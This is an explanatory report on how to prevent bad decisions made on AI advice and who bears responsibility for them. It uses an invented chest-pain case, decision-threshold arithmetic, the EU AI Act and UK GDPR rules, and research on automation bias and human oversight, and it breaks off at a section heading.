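# Human review or built-in limits: preventing bad decisions made on AI advice, and who is responsible for them

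## What is being decided, and by whom

An AI adviser is a computer system that gives a person an estimate or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors use such systems to help diagnose patients, and judges use them to estimate how likely an offender is to reoffend. The person can still decide badly even when the system gives accurate advice and reports how uncertain it is. Researchers disagree about how to prevent this. Some want a person to review each decision more carefully, some want the advice presented better, and some want limits built into the system that nobody can waive on the spot. They also disagree about whether the system's builders, the organisation that deployed it, or the person who made the decision should be responsible for the harm.

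In a hypothetical case, a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. An AI adviser estimates a 10% chance that he is having a heart attack, and its display shows that a second blood test is missing. The doctor reads both and sends him home.

The details are realistic. In *Time to Move On*, Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci (2019) report that as few as 10% of emergency patients with chest pain have acute coronary syndrome, the family of conditions that includes heart attacks. They also report that the patient's history, an examination and a first heart tracing are not enough to tell whether a patient has it. The blood test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. *Clinical Gray Zones of Cardiac Troponin Interpretation in the Emergency Department* describes rapid protocols that rely on a second sample an hour or two after the first.

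### The arithmetic

Set the cost of a needless night of observation at 1, and suppose that sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is 20 times as costly. Then, at a 10% chance:

- sending him home has an expected cost of 0.10 × 20 = 2.0;
- keeping him has an expected cost of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9.

The two options are equally bad when 20*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/21, or about 4.8%. The man should stay if his chance is higher than that, and it was twice as high.

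This sum uses the threshold model, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not. Treating is better when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). In the invented case, "treating" means keeping the man overnight, *B* is 20 and *H* is 1. The 10% must be the chance that he is having a heart attack now, and the 20 must be the loss from sending home a patient who is having one. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula counts an event twice if it enters both as a probability and as a loss.

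The doctor's third option was to wait for the second test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) analyzes this choice and derives one threshold for when to start testing and another for when to treat without testing. If two more hours in the department were a tenth as bad as a night, and the test settled the question, waiting would have had an expected loss of 0.1. Waiting would still have been the best of the three options if the test were occasionally wrong, and the doctor chose the worst.

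The argument here depends mostly on the ratio of 20, which is made up. At a ratio of 9 the threshold is exactly 10%, an example also used in *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014). So defending the doctor on the numbers means holding that a missed heart attack is less than nine times as bad as a needless night, which seems hard to defend. *Prognostic utility of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* cites evidence that patients wrongly sent home die at nearly twice the rate of those admitted, and *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* reports that most emergency physicians consider a miss rate below 1% acceptable. A miss rate is an average over many patients, not a cut-off for one, but a doctor who did use 1% as a cut-off would be treating a missed heart attack as 99 times as bad as a needless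 night, so a ratio of 20 is lenient to the doctor.

Doctors follow the formula only roughly. In the 2014 survey, Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, cases of lung clots and leukaemia. The formula correctly predicted that fewer would choose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, but a model that combined calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better. This report uses the formula as a standard for judging decisions, not as a description of how people make them.

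The remaining defence is that the doctor may have known something that was not among the system's inputs, as doctors often do. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* notes that clinicians admit patients with reassuring risk scores because of changing symptoms, other illnesses or social circumstances, and that, under guidelines, scores should support clinical judgment, not replace it. If such knowledge had brought the doctor's own estimate below 4.8%, the discharge would have been sound. But in the case as told, the doctor had no such knowledge and found the 10% reassuring.

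### Poor decisions and bad outcomes

Nine in ten such patients are not having a heart attack, so the man will probably be fine, but sending him home was still a poor decision. In this report, a poor decision is one that was wrong given what the decision-maker knew at the time, whatever happened next. Sending a hundred such patients home would miss about ten heart attacks, which is as bad as 200 needless nights in hospital. Keeping them all would mean about ninety needless nights. By the same definition, a doctor who discharges a patient whose true risk is 2% has decided well, even if the patient dies.

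People find this distinction hard to apply. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and reminded them to judge the thinking behind the decision. In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the odds were the same and the students knew them. The sample was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, supports the finding.

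Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when nobody knows what the decision-maker knew. That reason for judging by outcome is weaker when an AI adviser logs what it displays, because the 10% risk is on record. The bias also creates a practical problem, because inquiries start when a patient is harmed. About nine of every ten doctors who make this same discharge will never hear of it again, and they may well conclude that a 10% risk is safe.

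The distinction also affects what counts as wrong advice. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior emergency doctor whose AI system gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of B and 11% for all other conditions combined, and recommends the treatment for A. She gives it, but the patient has condition E, for which that treatment is dangerous. Holm and colleagues call this a medical error by the system, but that seems too quick. If the probabilities were sound, about one in four such patients has something other than A, and this patient was one of them. The recommendation was wrong only if the treatment's harm to that quarter outweighs its benefit to the rest. This is the threshold calculation again, and the example doesn't give the harms and benefits needed to do it.

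### The people and the arrangements

Three parties besides the patient were involved in the discharge. The *designer* builds the system and decides how it presents its advice. Here the designer chose to show a percentage and a note about the missing test, with no list of options and no threshold. The *operator*, here the hospital, is the organisation that deploys the system and sets its users' workload, training and targets. The *user*, here the doctor, receives the advice and makes the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses a similar pair of roles from the European Union's AI Act, "provider" for the developer and "deployer" for the organisation. It points out that the deployer's cycle of setting up, using and inspecting a system falls within the longer period in which the provider remains responsible for the system's design and updates.

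*Human-in-the-loop* means that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action, and to machine learning, where the person's corrections become training data. Baum and Laux offer a more precise test: someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them. They compare such a person to a gate. A person *on* the loop is more like a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can step in to stop or change it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes people *over* the loop, who set objectives and review results in bulk.

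By that test the doctor was already in the loop, because the system could not discharge anyone. So "keep a human in the loop" cannot be the remedy for this case unless it means something more, such as a second doctor's signature, or enough time and training for the first doctor to use the information properly. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people who are prepared and in a position to monitor a process and reduce its risks. Someone who must approve every case, but clicks "approve" without looking, is not providing oversight in this sense.

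An *architectural constraint* is a limit built into the system or workflow that applies regardless of what the reviewer decides at the time. For example, the hospital's software could block a discharge order while the estimate is above 5% and the second test is outstanding. This would be a *hard stop*, which, unlike a warning, the doctor cannot dismiss. A hard stop still depends on human judgment, but it moves that judgment from the doctor to whoever chose the 5%, perhaps months earlier and with no patient in view. Baum and Laux count such limits as a form of human control exercised in advance, provided that people can inspect how the limits work in practice and revise them.

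A *structured advisory system* falls between these. It sets out options, probabilities, assumptions and missing evidence in a fixed form and leaves the choice to a person. The adviser in the invented case did half of this. *Shared decision making in patients with low risk chest pain* (Hess, Hollander and colleagues, 2016) tested a fuller example, a paper decision aid that did not use AI, in six American emergency departments. The aid told a patient, for instance, that of every 100 similar people, 3 had a heart attack or "pre-heart attack" within 45 days and 97 did not. It listed four choices: a stress test now, an appointment with a heart specialist within one to three days, a visit to the patient's own doctor, or leaving the decision to the emergency doctor. A designer can also add *cognitive forcing*, a step that makes users think for themselves, such as recording their own estimate before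 they see the system's.

All of this assumes that the system is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that of a thousand patients given 10%, about a hundred are having a heart attack. If only thirty were, the discharge would have been the right decision by accident. A system that is calibrated in one place may not be in another. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Marchetta, Granata and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDE-ACS, a real model that combines troponin with age, heart tracing, kidney function and medical history to give each patient a probability of a heart attack. Its developers used data from more than 10,000 patients, and it then performed well in a similar number across seven international groups. Marchetta and colleagues still want its calibration checked in each population and workflow where doctors will use it. Calibration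 alone also doesn't make a system useful. In a department where a tenth of chest-pain patients are having heart attacks, a system that showed 10% for every patient would be perfectly calibrated but would not help doctors tell which patients those are.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of *commission*, in which the user follows wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, in which the user misses something because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both in an experiment with faulty drug alerts. The discharge would have been an error of commission if the doctor had relied on a mistaken 2% on the display, or an error of omission if the display had not mentioned the missing test and the doctor had not noticed it was missing.

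In the case as told, everything on the display was correct, but the doctor did not take the right action. This is closer to *under-reliance* (rejecting correct advice) than to *over-reliance* (following wrong advice), though even "under-reliance" fits only loosely because the system recommended nothing. The difference affects the choice of remedy, since training doctors to distrust machines might not help one who reads 10% as "probably fine", and could make matters worse.

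### Deciding for oneself and for someone else

The doctor made the choice, although the patient carried the risk. Who decides affects the calculation too, because the ratio of 20 reflects a person's values, and the doctor had only guessed at the patient's. Djulbegovic and colleagues revised the threshold model to include how heavily the decision-maker weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. If the man minds a night in hospital twice as much as the doctor assumed, his threshold rises to 1/11, about 9.1%, and at 10% he should still stay, though only just. If he minds it three times as much (he may have a child alone at home), his threshold is 3/23, about 13%, and going home is the right decision for him. A discharge that would be a poor decision if the doctor based it on a guess can therefore be reasonable if the patient chooses it based on his own values.

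Baron and Hershey's students seem to have felt something like this. They rated the same risky operations with a physician deciding and with the patient deciding. The average rating across the four cases of each kind was 0.24 for the physician and 0.79 for the patient. A bad result also lowered the patient's rating less than the physician's in the heart cases, but barely less in the liver cases.

Hess and colleagues tested what happens when patients are told their risk. Of 898 low-risk patients, about half went through a decision aid with their clinician and the rest had usual care. In the first group, 37% chose with their clinician to be admitted for heart testing, compared with 52% in the second, and the trial found no major cardiac events due to the aid. These patients faced risks far lower than 10%, so the result doesn't justify sending the invented patient home. It does suggest that clinicians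 deciding alone may be more cautious than patients want, the opposite of the mistake in the case.

In many settings the person at risk cannot make the decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who weighs a reoffending score when deciding on parole, where the prisoner has a stake but no say in the decision. An unconscious patient has no say either. This complicates *informed acceptance*, a user's decision to go ahead after being told honestly how uncertain the system is. The doctor gave informed acceptance when he chose to discharge his patient, but the discharged patient did not, because nobody told him about the 10% or the missing test.

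The case raises two questions. The first is what would have prevented the decision: a better-placed reviewer, better-structured advice, or a system that blocked the discharge order. The second is who is responsible for it. The law may place *liability*, a duty to pay compensation or bear punishment, on someone who deserves little moral blame. It is also possible that nothing the designer, the hospital or the doctor did meets the usual conditions for blame. If the man's heart does fail that night, the result would then be what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person is to blame.

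## The case for giving a person the last word

The doctor already had the last word on the man with chest pain, and he made a bad decision. People who would still leave the decision with him argue that taking it away would do more harm than it prevented, and that better advice would prevent most of the errors. Their argument doesn't depend on doctors seldom making mistakes.

### What a person adds

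A model uses only the inputs its designer chose, while the doctor can also observe the patient. Suppose the doctor notices that the pain comes only when the man twists, and the system has no field for that. For going home to become better than a night in hospital, this sign would have to lower the chance of a heart attack from 10% to below the 4.8% threshold, or from odds of 1 to 9 to below 1 to 20. A new sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common it is among patients who are having heart attacks divided by how common it is among those who aren't. The ratio needed here is below 9/20, or 0.45. The sign would therefore be enough if it were a little under half as common among heart-attack patients, provided that the system hadn't already picked it up through another input. That is a modest requirement for a bedside observation, but a software rule that blocked every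 discharge above a 5% risk could not take the sign into account. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has the same worry about government by computer, where he sees a risk of "loss of responsiveness to individual circumstances".

A person can also answer for the decision. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) starts this argument from the debate over autonomous weapons. Opponents of those weapons hold that a machine cannot recognise the worth of a human life, so letting it kill shows disregard for the people it kills. Jovchevski and colleagues extend this to other high-stakes decisions, arguing that someone who decides about another person's life owes that person reasons drawn from the case itself, such as the heart tracing or the blood test. They don't think it is enough that the system is usually right, since that is a reason about the system.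 They also hold that an error made by deferring to a machine is morally worse than the same error made by a machine openly given the authority to decide.

That seems too strong. If the system is right more often than the doctor, a patient who wants to live would want the doctor to defer, and "it does better than I do" is a reasonable justification. The argument works better against what Jovchevski and colleagues call *strong* automation bias, which means following advice while aware of evidence against it. (In the *weak* kind, the user never looks at the evidence.) In their hypothetical example, a radiologist sees that a lung nodule has spiky edges and that the patient has a long history of smoking, both well-known warning signs, but discharges the patient because the system marked the nodule benign. The patient can fairly ask why the radiologist set those signs aside, and "I trusted the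 system" doesn't answer that question.

Another argument is that people have a right to choose badly. English law protects this right through the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which nobody may treat an adult as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. If the man had heard "10%, with one test outstanding" and gone home anyway, a software block would have overridden his choice about his own body. But the doctor can't claim that right, because he wasn't the one taking the risk. The argument is strong when people consult an AI about their own health or money, but weak in the case described, where nobody told the patient about the 10%.

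Jovchevski and colleagues offer an autonomy argument for professionals. A radiologist who believes a nodule is dangerous but discharges the patient on an AI system's advice is acting against his own judgment, so he isn't governing himself. They concede that the argument fails when he is unsure and trusts the system more than himself, because deferring then follows from his own reasoning. But they argue that a professional who keeps deferring while the system's errors pile up has stopped revising his beliefs.

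### How the law adopts the view

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a class that includes many used in hiring, education, policing and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of "automation bias", particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for people's decisions.

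These duties are weaker than they look. The provider must make awareness possible, but the article sets no standard for how often overseers must catch errors. It also doesn't require anyone to approve each output, so a person *on* the loop, who can step in but need not, could often satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

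Hard stops are also difficult to reconcile with Article 14. The article allows a provider to build oversight measures into a system, but it also protects the doctor's power to disregard the system's estimate. If the designer blocked discharges whenever the estimate was above 5%, the doctor would lose that power. The protection applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the designer could still argue that a block is proportionate when a wrong discharge can kill.

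As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and policing, and a year later to AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The law firm Cooley places medical devices in the 2028 group, which would presumably include a chest-pain adviser. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

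Britain addresses this question through data protection law. The UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), now treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". When such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must inform them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Conditions are stricter for sensitive data, including health data, so a hospital whose software discharged patients by itself would need either their explicit consent or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the legal blog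 Inside Privacy.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human review is meaningful only if the reviewer can influence the outcome, has the authority to change it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes the relevant data into account. The review must happen before every decision takes effect, so spot checks aren't enough. A human resources manager who looks through the lateness records before issuing a warning meets this standard.

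The ICO also says that designing a system doesn't count as involvement, because design happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. Baum and Laux, by contrast, count limits set in advance as a form of human control. On the ICO's account, whoever chose the 5% cut-off months ago took no part in the decision about this man. Yet the ICO also treats a simple preset rule, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, as a human decision that a machine merely applies. The draft doesn't settle whether a hard stop tied to an AI estimate counts as a human decision. A person wrote the rule, but the system's estimate determines which side of it the patient falls on.

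Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026, don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI materially influenced the outcome. The chest-pain doctor read the estimate and was free to act against it, so his involvement was probably meaningful. If so, the patient gets none of these safeguards, which include the right to information about the decision.

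For recommendations that officials sign, Huq turns to an older rule, the *Tameside* duty to inquire. It comes from a case reported in 1977 about whether a minister could make a council go ahead with a reorganisation of its schools. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* explains that the duty requires decision-makers to acquaint themselves with the relevant information. The law firm Browne Jacobson applies it to AI in local government, saying that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are. If a housing officer signed a refusal because a model gave the application a low score, a court could still ask what she knew about the score, including what it measured and which of the applicant's circumstances it left out.

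The *Tameside* test may be the best legal expression of the view, because it requires a court to examine what the person did with the last word. But it applies only to public bodies, and it requires only reasonable steps, so an official who made sensible inquiries and then weighed the answers badly might well pass. It isn't a test of clinical judgment, but by analogy the doctor failed it. He understood the system well enough, but he decided without waiting for a relevant blood test that was two hours away.

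### From a stop button to a conversation

All these rules depend on whether a person's involvement is real. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, try to make that exact with an idea from the theory of computation. An *oracle machine* is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. In their model the outside source is a person. A question is a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the power to halt the machine doesn't count. They distinguish three arrangements, each with an example from a route planner:

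- *Trivial monitoring*: there are no real queries. The planner shows one route, and the driver can take it or ignore it.
- *Endpoint action*: there is exactly one real query, and the person's answer is the output. The planner shows the fastest route, the most economical and so on, and the driver picks one.
- *Involved interaction*: there is more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", the planner asks when and with what luggage, and it may end up suggesting the train.

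A machine that can consult a person repeatedly can solve more problems than one that gets a single answer from the same person at the end. In computability theory, the first arrangement (involved interaction) corresponds to a Turing reduction and the second (endpoint action) to a many-one reduction.

The chest-pain doctor was in an endpoint arrangement. A lender's employee apparently was too in the *SCHUFA* case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023. But the lender relied so heavily on an agency's credit score that the court treated the decision as solely automated. Chiodo and colleagues read this as an endpoint arrangement that had turned into trivial monitoring, because a machine could have done everything the employee did.

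Human monitoring can be worse than useless if everyone else relies on it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The driver could brake or steer but had done neither for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, and first warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver, who was allegedly watching a phone, was the only one to face criminal liability. Chiodo and colleagues call people who absorb the blame for a machine in this way "moral crumple zones", a term they borrow from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish.

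Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action, in which a person makes one decision at the end, and ideally involved interaction, in which the machine queries the person along the way. More queries give the person more influence, more chances to apply their own values, and a better view of the intermediate steps, where mistakes may show up before they do harm. These benefits are theoretical, and the paper offers no measurements of them. It also describes an "unavoidable" trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and explaining the system. With endpoint action, it is clear who made the decision, but that person may have no idea how the machine arrived at the options. With involved interaction, the person understands more along the way, but their answers change what the machine does next and its questions change how they think, so it may be impossible to tell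 afterwards whose contribution caused the harm.

The difficulty is real, but "unavoidable" overstates it. The machine in the model is deterministic, so anyone with a log of the person's answers can rerun the exchange, or change one answer and see what the machine would have asked next. The log can't show whether the person would then have answered the later questions differently, which limits how finely anyone can apportion blame. But the same problem arises when two doctors discuss a case, and we don't treat it as a reason for doctors to stop consulting each other.

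The model also leaves out the limits on what a person can do, which matter a good deal for the doctor. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that asking someone 20 yes-or-no questions in a row is formally equivalent to offering one choice among 2²⁰ (over a million) options. A person can answer the 20 questions but cannot choose among a million options, and the improved version of the view depends on differences of this kind.

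### Structured advice

The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, another of Chiodo and colleagues' cases, involved no AI, but it shows what can happen when the person with the last word has too little information. The alarm system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without a location. An employee on his third day phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. French alarms never call the brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. Automatic calls are one possible remedy. Supporters of structured advice would start instead by telling the employee where the fire is.

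The doctor's display showed him one number and one note. A fuller display would list the options first, since a busy doctor may not think of them all. This table uses the same invented figures as before, measures losses in needless nights in hospital, and assumes that a second test settles the question. The last column is for the father with a child alone at home, who minds time in hospital three times as much.

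| Option | Expected loss, as the doctor assumed | Expected loss, for the father |
|---|---|---|
| Go home now | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Stay overnight | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Wait for the second test | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The father was right to choose going home over staying the night, but if waiting is also an option, he should wait. A display that left out the option to wait would have misled him even if every number on it were correct.

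Next, the display would give the 10% probability as a frequency (ten of every hundred patients like this one are having a heart attack). Beside it would be the 4.8% threshold for action and the ratio of 20 behind it, which the doctor or patient could change. The display could also show how far the ratio would have to move before the advice changed. As before, going home beats a night in hospital only if the ratio is below nine. Going home beats waiting only if 0.10 × *R* is less than 0.1, where *R* is the ratio, which would mean that a missed heart attack is *less* bad than a needless night. Nobody thinks that, so once waiting is an option, the case against the discharge hardly depends on the invented 20.

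The display would also show how much the missing evidence is worth. Without the second test, the best option has an expected loss of 0.9 of a night. With it, the loss falls to 0.1, so the test is worth 0.8 of a night. Real tests make mistakes, though. Suppose this one came back clear for 95% of patients who weren't having a heart attack and, wrongly, for 10% of those who were. A clear result would then cut the man's chance of a heart attack from 10% to about 1.2%, and he could go home. With these errors included, waiting for the test would have an expected loss of about 0.35, still the lowest of the three options. The display would list its assumptions too, chiefly that its estimates are calibrated in this hospital and that the man resembles the patients in its data.

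The display would end with the best counterargument to whichever option looks best. In this case, the counterargument is that nine in ten such patients are fine, beds are short, and the doctor may have noticed something the system missed. The display can show how strong that extra evidence would need to be. Pain that comes only on twisting might well have a likelihood ratio under 0.45, which would make going home better than a night in hospital. But for going home to be better than a two-hour wait, the man's chance of a heart attack would have to fall below 0.5%, which takes a ratio of about 0.045. The sign would have to be some 22 times rarer among heart-attack patients than among the others. So the doctor's private knowledge could plausibly justify sending the man home instead of keeping him overnight, but it looks like a weak reason to skip the two-hour wait.

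People who favour structured advice disagree about tables of losses, because such a table comes very close to a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's analysis. Designers have to choose between showing the threshold, which doctors might follow blindly, and leaving it out, which risks the mistake in this case.

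The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that systems should give no recommendation. In his *hypothesis-driven* support, the user names a possibility and the system lists the evidence for and against it. The doctor might enter "muscle strain", read both lists, then do the same for "heart attack". This keeps him reasoning and leaves him no recommendation to accept without thinking. But it seems a poor fit for his mistake, which was to think 10% was low enough to act on. He had read the evidence about the man's heart correctly, and no amount of evidence about the diagnosis would have shown him that 10% was too high.

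Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two ways to add friction instead. One is a *reflection machine*, which questions the user before they act on the system's output. It might ask why the system produced this output, what else could explain the symptoms, or whether anything about this patient is unusual. The user has to engage with the questions but remains free to decide. In the emergency department, it might ask the doctor what he expected the second test to show and why he was not waiting for it.

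Doctors may defer to the reflection machine just as they would to the adviser. Jovchevski and colleagues think the risk is smaller because the machine asks questions and doesn't assert facts. That helps less than they suggest, since a question such as "Have you considered sending him home?" can steer a doctor without asserting any facts. They do acknowledge that a reflection machine is no use when decisions take seconds, that users may learn to type whatever makes the prompt go away, and that over months a user and a conversational system may settle into questions and answers that no longer challenge the user.

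A *defeater* is a signal built into the system that its output may be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues take the idea from Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025). An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the data or the processing, for instance by warning that the first blood sample is unreliable because it was taken too soon after the pain began. A *rebutting* defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion. For example, when the system recommends treating condition A, it also displays the laboratory values that fit condition B better. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because they show the user the contrary evidence. They accept that too many defeaters would overload users or lead them to ignore all of them.

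Both tools are meant for people who trust a system too much, but the doctor failed to act on a display that was correct. A defeater against the 10% figure might have made things worse by giving him a reason to dismiss it. To help him, the designer would have to direct the challenge at his own plan, once he had entered the discharge order.

### What supporters should expect to find

If doctors have useful information that the system lacks, the outcomes of their overrides should reflect it. When they send patients home despite an estimated 10% chance of a heart attack, and the alternative was a night in hospital, fewer than 1 in 21 of those patients should turn out to be having one. If the figure is nearer 1 in 10, the doctors' extra knowledge didn't help and the overrides did harm. Among patients whom doctors keep in although the system puts them below the threshold, more than 1 in 21 should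 be having a heart attack.

A person with an AI adviser should also do better than the adviser alone. Doing better than the unaided person isn't enough, because the improvement could come entirely from the AI. Reviewers with time, authority and information should catch more wrong advice than reviewers who can only approve or stop. If Chiodo and colleagues are right, repeated interaction should also do better than a single final decision.

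Structured advice should change what doctors do about the man with chest pain. Doctors who see the options, the threshold and the value of the missing test should discharge fewer patients at 10% than doctors who see only the percentage. They should still send patients home at 2% if the only alternative is a night in hospital, but not if a two-hour wait for a test would settle the question. Reflection machines and defeaters should reduce acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice, since a prompt that made doctors doubt all advice equally would prevent some errors but cause others.

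If doctors know relevant things that the system doesn't, we would expect hard stops to block a noticeable number of decisions that doctors had good reason to make. If hard stops block hardly any such decisions, this argument for giving doctors the last word is much weaker.

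## The case for limits built into the system

People who favour built-in limits are more concerned about the errors a tired doctor will miss than about what a doctor's judgment might add. They argue that a safeguard is weak if it depends on someone, however able, noticing a rare error at the end of a long shift. They would rather arrange the work so that the error cannot take effect.

### What automation leaves to people

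The classic source for this view is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Automation makes it harder for operators to take over. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert who has only watched for years may be a novice again when they have to take over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job needs more skill than usual. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes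 before a shift to learn this, time they would not have in an emergency.

Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge considers checking those decisions "an impossible task", since the operator has no good basis for judging which ones to accept.

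Only part of this applies to the chest-pain doctor, who examines patients all day rather than monitoring a machine that rarely needs attention. It applies better to a second doctor whom the hospital might add to check discharges. Suppose she signs off 40 discharges a shift and one in 400 is badly wrong. She will see one bad discharge every ten shifts on average, and her other checks will change nothing. The argument about skill may also apply in the long run, if young doctors always see the system's estimate and never learn to make their own.

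Bainbridge recommended practice, training and better alarms rather than removing people, and she thought a process should shut down automatically when stopping it is simple and cheap. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, similarly recommends that designers of AI for high-consequence work provide a "safe fallback state". In the chest-pain case, the emergency department can keep the man for two hours until the second test. An aircraft in flight has no such option, so the chest-pain case suits an automatic stop better than many of Bainbridge's examples.

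### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) makes a related argument about courts, police forces and welfare offices. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy papers. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

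Green thinks these policies have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He cites research in which people discount accurate advice, rely on inaccurate advice, and usually make matters worse when they depart from the algorithm. He mentions an exception, a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

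The second flaw is that oversight rules make bad systems look safe and push the blame down to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match. The chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

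Green also accuses the Wisconsin Supreme Court of contradicting itself in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court allowed judges to use a risk score as long as it informed the sentence without determining it. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. This is a good objection to the court's reason for upholding the sentence, but not to its general rule, because a score can change some sentences without determining every one.

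Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, showing that the use crosses no "red line" (his examples include police facial recognition), that the algorithm is reliable enough for the task, and that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. Evidence for the last point would come from experiments, preferably with laypeople first and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology in 2018, under which the city council decides.

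Supporters of hard limits can use Green's criticisms, but he doesn't fully share their position. He would let algorithms take over mainly where they are trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, he would leave it with people by default, even if the algorithm is trustworthy, and add the algorithm only if research showed that it helped. The chest-pain decision seems to be of this kind, because it requires weighing a prediction against what the patient cares about. Green's remedy would have applied earlier, when the hospital was choosing the adviser. If the hospital had first tried the display on its own doctors, it might have found that some of them read 10% as reassuring.

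### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

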